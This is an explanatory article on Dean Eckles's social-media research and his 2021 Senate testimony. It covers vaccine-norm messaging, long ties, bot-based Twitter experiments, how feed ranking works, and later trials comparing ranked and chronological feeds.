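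The other objection is that outsiders can't properly check research done inside a company. Public archives hold data from the election and feedback studies, but outsiders can't test a different layout or message on Facebook's users. The link-sharing results suggest that access to detailed records would still help a lot. An outsider who knew only people's age and gender would have overstated the ratio by 231%, and most of the improvement on that estimate came from Facebook's records of past sharing.

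## Research and Senate testimony at MIT

At MIT, Eckles could no longer count on being able to change what Facebook showed its users when a study required it. He and his coauthors ran experiments in surveys and operated their own Twitter accounts. For some questions, they went back to Facebook's records, working with a coauthor at the company.

### Vaccination norms

During the pandemic, Facebook invited its users to take a survey about COVID-19, which drew more than two million responses from 67 countries. Eckles, Aral, Avinash Collis of the University of Texas at Austin and three others added a randomized experiment with 484,239 participants in 23 of those countries. They report it in *Providing normative information increases intentions to accept a COVID-19 vaccine*.

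Between October 2020 and March 2021, participants read what share of people in their country had said they would take a vaccine. They were randomly assigned to read this before or after a detailed question about their own intentions, and those who read it afterwards served as the control group. One version counted only people who had answered "yes" in the previous month. Another gave the share who "may" take a vaccine, which also included people who did not know.

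The broad message raised intentions by 0.039 on a five-point scale and the narrow one by 0.033. These effects were small, but average intention had risen by only 0.11 between November 2020 and January 2021, a period full of vaccine news. The broad message led an extra 1.6% of people to say they would at least probably accept a vaccine, and an extra 1.9% to say they definitely would. It worked mainly on people who had been unsure. Similar messages about masks had mixed results, and those about physical distancing had no clear effect.

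The message appeals to consensus, the strategy that seemed to put off many students in the Stanford experiments. Here the estimated effect of the broad version was positive in all but one country. Some individuals may still have reacted against it, which a country's average may not show.

The experiment measured intentions, but a separate survey of 1,350 Americans gives some idea of how well intentions predict vaccination. People who said they would probably accept a vaccine were 23.1 percentage points more likely than people who were unsure to report weeks later that they had received one. Those who said "definitely" were another 17.2 points more likely. If people whose intentions strengthened after reading the broad message then behaved like those who already held those intentions, vaccination would rise by (1.6% × 0.231) + (1.9% × 0.172), or about 0.7 percentage points. That is probably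 optimistic, because someone who moved to "probably" after reading one sentence may be less committed than someone who already held that view.

Carey, Keirns and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they told people how much of the public supported vaccination (*Minimal effects from injunctive norm and contentiousness treatments on COVID-19 vaccine intentions*, 2022). Their message was about approval rather than what others planned to do. Their samples were much smaller (1,315 people each in Canada and New Hampshire, and 5,456 in Great Britain), so they could easily have missed an effect of 0.04 points. The two studies are compatible if such messages help slightly.

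### Long ties and economic well-being

A long tie connects two people who have no other contacts in common. Sociologists have long argued that such ties are valuable because they bring news, such as a job opening, that a person's other friends don't have. Eckles, with Jahani, Fraiberger and other colleagues, looked for this pattern among American Facebook users in *Long ties, disruptive life events, and economic prosperity* (2023). They counted two people as connected if each had replied to or mentioned the other in public comments between December 2020 and June 2021.

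People with a larger share of long ties lived in richer zip codes, logged in from more devices and donated more often to fundraisers on Facebook. This held among people of similar age, gender, activity and number of contacts. Among people with similar shares of long ties, those who interacted more with these contacts also did better on these measures, so the advantage was not limited to weak acquaintances.

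These findings are all correlations. Long ties may make people richer, but richer people can also afford to travel and eat out, which helps them keep up with friends in different circles. Jahani and colleagues think both probably happen and say their data can't separate the two. They also lacked data on individual incomes and had to rely on the proxies.

They had somewhat better evidence on where long ties come from. They compared people who had moved to another state or changed high schools with similar people who had not, usually many years after the event.

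| Event and ties counted | Share of long ties, with the event | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Moved to another state, all ties | 33.7% | 29.7% |
| Moved to another state, only ties in the current state | 28.7% | 27.6% |
| Changed high school, all ties | 35.2% | 31.9% |
| Changed high school, only ties from outside school | 34.8% | 31.8% |
| High school closed, all ties | 46.4% | 43.7% |

Movers naturally keep some friends from their old state, but they also had slightly more long ties within the new one. This suggests that moving changes how people make friends later, though another possible explanation is that outgoing people are more likely to move.

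School closures help with this problem because students don't choose them. The researchers compared students who were at a school around the time it closed with earlier students of the same school. After adjusting for school and age, they estimated that a closure raised the share of long ties by 1.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 1.9).

Changing schools can't be the whole explanation, though. Among affected students, 17.3% reported attending several high schools, compared with 14.3% of other students, a difference of only 3 percentage points. If the closures worked only by making those extra students transfer, each transfer would have to raise a student's share of long ties by about 40 points, but people who changed schools differ from others by only about 3. Probably many students left a transfer off their profile, or the closures scattered the friends even of students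 who didn't transfer. The closures are decent evidence that disruption creates long ties, but weak evidence about the effect of a transfer. They don't test whether those ties make anyone richer.

### Mutual contacts and corrections on Twitter

Long ties are scarce partly because friends of friends tend to become friends, which sociologists call triadic closure. If Anna and Tom both know Maria, they often end up connected. They may value having a friend in common, or they may simply meet at Maria's parties or share her hobbies. The difference matters to a platform deciding whether to show mutual contacts when it suggests people to follow.

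Mosleh, Eckles and Rand (2025), in *Tendencies toward triadic closure*, used a field experiment on Twitter, now called X, to separate these explanations. According to MIT Sloan, they created human-looking bot accounts that followed users, randomly varied whether each user had a mutual connection with the bot, and checked whether the user followed back. A mutual connection raised the follow-back rate by 35%. Mosleh and colleagues concluded that people do tend to close triangles, but much less strongly than observational studies had implied. In an earlier Twitter experiment by the same three researchers and Cameron Martel, sharing a political party roughly tripled the follow-back rate.

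The same four researchers used bots to study corrections in *Perverse downstream consequences of debunking* (2021). The bots replied to 2,000 users who had shared false political news, politely linking to a fact-check. Over the next day, the quality of the news sources these users retweeted fell by about 1%, and the language of their retweets became about 3% more toxic. The posts they wrote themselves did not change significantly. The effects were small and measured over only one day. They concern what users shared next, so a correction could still have persuaded the user, or onlookers, that the original story was false.

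A later experiment tried to make people less likely to ignore corrections. In *Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online* (2025), partisan bots followed some users and liked three of their posts, then corrected them a day later. This small social connection made users more likely to respond when the bot supported their own party, though responses could be hostile.

### The 2021 testimony

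Eckles testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Commerce Committee in December 2021, soon after Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked internal documents about the harm the company's products might do. He thought it quite plausible that ranking causes some harms, and also that it prevents others and has some benefits. He argued that nobody had good evidence on whether the benefits outweighed the harms.

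He began with how ranking works. There are more ways to order 100 posts than there are atoms in the universe, so a platform scores each post separately. It predicts how likely the viewer is to take various actions, multiplies each probability by a weight, and adds up the results:

score = w<sub>like</sub> × P(like) + w<sub>comment</sub> × P(comment) + … + w<sub>hide</sub> × P(hide)

Actions such as hiding a post have negative weights. Some platforms also predict whether a viewer would call a post important or informative in a survey.

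In an invented example, a like has a weight of 1, a comment 5 and a hide −20. A viewer has a 20% chance of liking a fishing photo, a 4% chance of commenting and a 0.1% chance of hiding it, so it scores 0.20 + 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.38. A political post with chances of 5%, 10% and 2% scores 0.05 + 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.15 and appears lower. Without the penalty for hiding, the political post would rank higher, with 0.55 against 0.40. Eckles told senators that companies could disclose such weights without revealing the models that predict these actions. A reported formula for TikTok matched his description, except that it seemed to lack negative signals and survey answers.

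Measuring the effects of ranking is harder. One method compares the algorithm's ordering of the posts available to a user with a chronological feed. Eckles explained that this leaves out how ranking affects whom users follow. He gave the example of a relative who posts about fishing and about politics you dislike. The algorithm shows you the fishing posts and hides most of the political ones, which looks like a filter bubble (a feed that shields people from opposing views). But a chronological feed might show you so many political posts that you unfollow the relative, and then you would see none of them.

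Randomized trials allow for some of this, because participants have time to change whom they follow. Eckles discussed a long-running Twitter trial in which politicians reached more people through the ranked feed than through a chronological one, with right-leaning parties gaining more in several countries. He pointed out that politicians had tuned their posts to the ranked feed most users had. If everyone switched to the chronological feed, politicians would change what they posted and when, which is a form of interference that spreads through publishers as well as friends. Eckles would not have been surprised if key results then disappeared or reversed.

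He also warned against assuming that chronological feeds are better. In a leaked Facebook test from 2018, users given a chronological feed saw far more spam and other likely bad content, and hid many more posts. They also spent more time on the site and brought in more revenue. Simple rankings can also be easy to manipulate. Eckles and his colleagues had joined public political WhatsApp groups in India and watched members coordinate to push dozens of hashtags onto Twitter's list of trending topics during the 2019 election. WhatsApp has no ranked feed, yet rumours spreading there had led to lynchings.

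Eckles's firmest recommendations were about research. He asked Congress to protect outside researchers who collect public posts or set up test accounts, since platforms oppose these methods and the researchers risk being sued or prosecuted under computer-crime law. He also wanted clearer privacy rules, so that companies would know what data they could share, and he urged senators not to discourage A/B tests. When asked what worried him about prediction, he described a firm using a person's purchases to work out how to persuade them in politics, returning to the theme of his 2010 paper on persuasion profiles.

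### The case for acting sooner

The other three witnesses wanted Congress to do more. Rose Jackson of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, blamed a business model that depends on collecting personal data and selling targeted ads. Jackson argued that companies will keep showing harmful content whatever the consequences, because outrage keeps people clicking. Jessica González of the advocacy group Free Press Action listed harms including housing ads that Facebook had kept from Black users and voting misinformation that platforms removed less often in languages other than English. Both called for strong privacy laws.

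James Poulos of the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank, saw algorithms as tools that an unaccountable elite uses for control. He distrusted federal judgements about harm and wanted Congress to guarantee Americans the right to own powerful computer chips and bitcoin.

Eckles's doubts about the overall effect of ranking don't weaken González's strongest examples. A regulator can act against discriminatory housing ads without knowing whether feeds make society better or worse overall. His argument is stronger against proposals that depend on a comparison with a neutral feed, such as making companies liable for whatever their algorithms "amplify". It is also relevant to Senator John Thune's claim that filter bubbles contribute to polarization. Thune had proposed a bill giving users an unfiltered alternative, and Eckles allowed that requiring such a choice might still help researchers.

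Senator Brian Schatz objected to another part of the testimony, in which Eckles suggested teaching ethics to engineers and making them aware of the damage to Facebook's reputation. Schatz replied that engineers build what their employers tell them to, and that only a legal duty not to harm users could offset the pressure to maximize clicks. Eckles had no particular evidence from his research against this argument.

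### Feed experiments since 2021

In the largest trial of chronological feeds, academics working with Meta switched randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users to one for three months around the 2020 US election (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*). These users saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, although those on Facebook saw less uncivil language. Their political attitudes and knowledge did not measurably change. The results support Eckles's warning against presuming that chronological feeds are better.

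The users also spent much less time on the platforms, the opposite of the leaked 2018 result. Eckles had cautioned that the earlier effects might reverse as people lowered their expectations and visited less. That may have happened, though the two trials also differed in their participants and comparison rankings.

Results from Twitter (now X) are less favourable to ranking. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the posts Twitter's algorithm chose for people with those a chronological feed would have shown them. The algorithm favoured angry posts and posts hostile to the other party, and people did not prefer the political posts it picked. The study can't show what the same people would see after months on a chronological feed, for the reason Eckles gave with the fishing relative. But it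 shows that a large platform's weighted predictions could fail to reflect what users said they wanted, even though Eckles had described established platforms as doing more than maximizing short-run engagement.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran a trial that let users adapt. In 2023 they assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched from chronological to ranked moved towards more conservative positions on several issues. Those who switched the other way did not move back. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after switching to the chronological feed.

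The study strongly supports Eckles's point that an algorithm works partly by changing whom people follow. Simply comparing the two feeds at the end would have missed this effect, because the chronological feed already contained accounts that people had found through the ranked one. But his statement that clear evidence of harm or benefit was lacking is now out of date, since the study provides good evidence that one platform's ranking shifted political opinions in one period, whether or not that counts as a harm. His prediction about publishers remains untested, because all of these trials changed the feed for a small share of users and gave politicians and media companies little reason to post differently.

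Researchers could run the X trial without the company's help because X lets users choose between the two feeds, a benefit of user choice that Eckles had anticipated. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, instead used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers during the 2024 campaign. Increasing or decreasing hostile partisan content for ten days changed participants' feelings towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Outside researchers can evidently do more than they could in 2021, but they still can't test what would happen if everyone's feed changed, or follow users for years.

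### Predicting long-term effects

Companies can run longer trials but rarely do. The August 2026 paper by Eckles, Bakshy and others came out of a workshop where 26 experts discussed alternatives. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical problem, in which a company tests a new ranking algorithm. After a week, the company knows how the change affected clicks, comments and return visits, and wants to predict how many people will use the service daily in six months.

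The experts largely agreed that effects rarely switch between positive and negative over time. At Netflix, a decision made after two weeks would have matched the one made after two months in 95% of 200 tests. The size of an effect can still change a lot. One Pinterest feature raised daily use by 7% at first and by 2.5% later.

Reversals are more common in a few cases:

- **Content quality.** Facebook removed some quality rules, such as penalties for clickbait, from a random group's ranking. After a month these users were more active, with about 0.4% more posts viewed. After two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above the comparison group's.
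- **Aggressive charging in games.** This brings in money until players leave.
- **Pricing.** On travel sites, a short test can mislead because people book at different times before a trip.

The first exception matters most to the argument about feeds. A company that judged ranking changes only by the first few weeks of activity would tend to keep clickbait, even if removing it would be better for the business.

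The experts thought that, for most decisions, it is hard to find a better predictor of the long-term effect than the early effect on the outcome a company cares about. They were sceptical of complicated indices that combine many measures, partly because managers stop trusting a number nobody can explain. They also preferred to learn the link between early and late effects from past experiments, since heavy users in one month tend to be heavy users later for reasons unrelated to any change to the site. In a 21-month trial at the music service Pandora, several observational methods gave biased estimates of the long-term effect of ads, and some got its direction wrong.

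Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long experiment. They acknowledge some doubt about how rare reversals are, because few long experiments exist and companies usually stop a test early if it is going very badly or very well. The outcomes are also mostly things companies want, such as use and revenue, and a change could raise both for years while leaving people worse informed.

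They add that chatbots may have a similar problem when the change is to the language model or its standing instructions instead of a ranking algorithm, but they offer no chatbot data. The experts generally found that a short-term measure predicts well only for changes like those it was developed on, so chatbot companies would probably need long experiments of their own.
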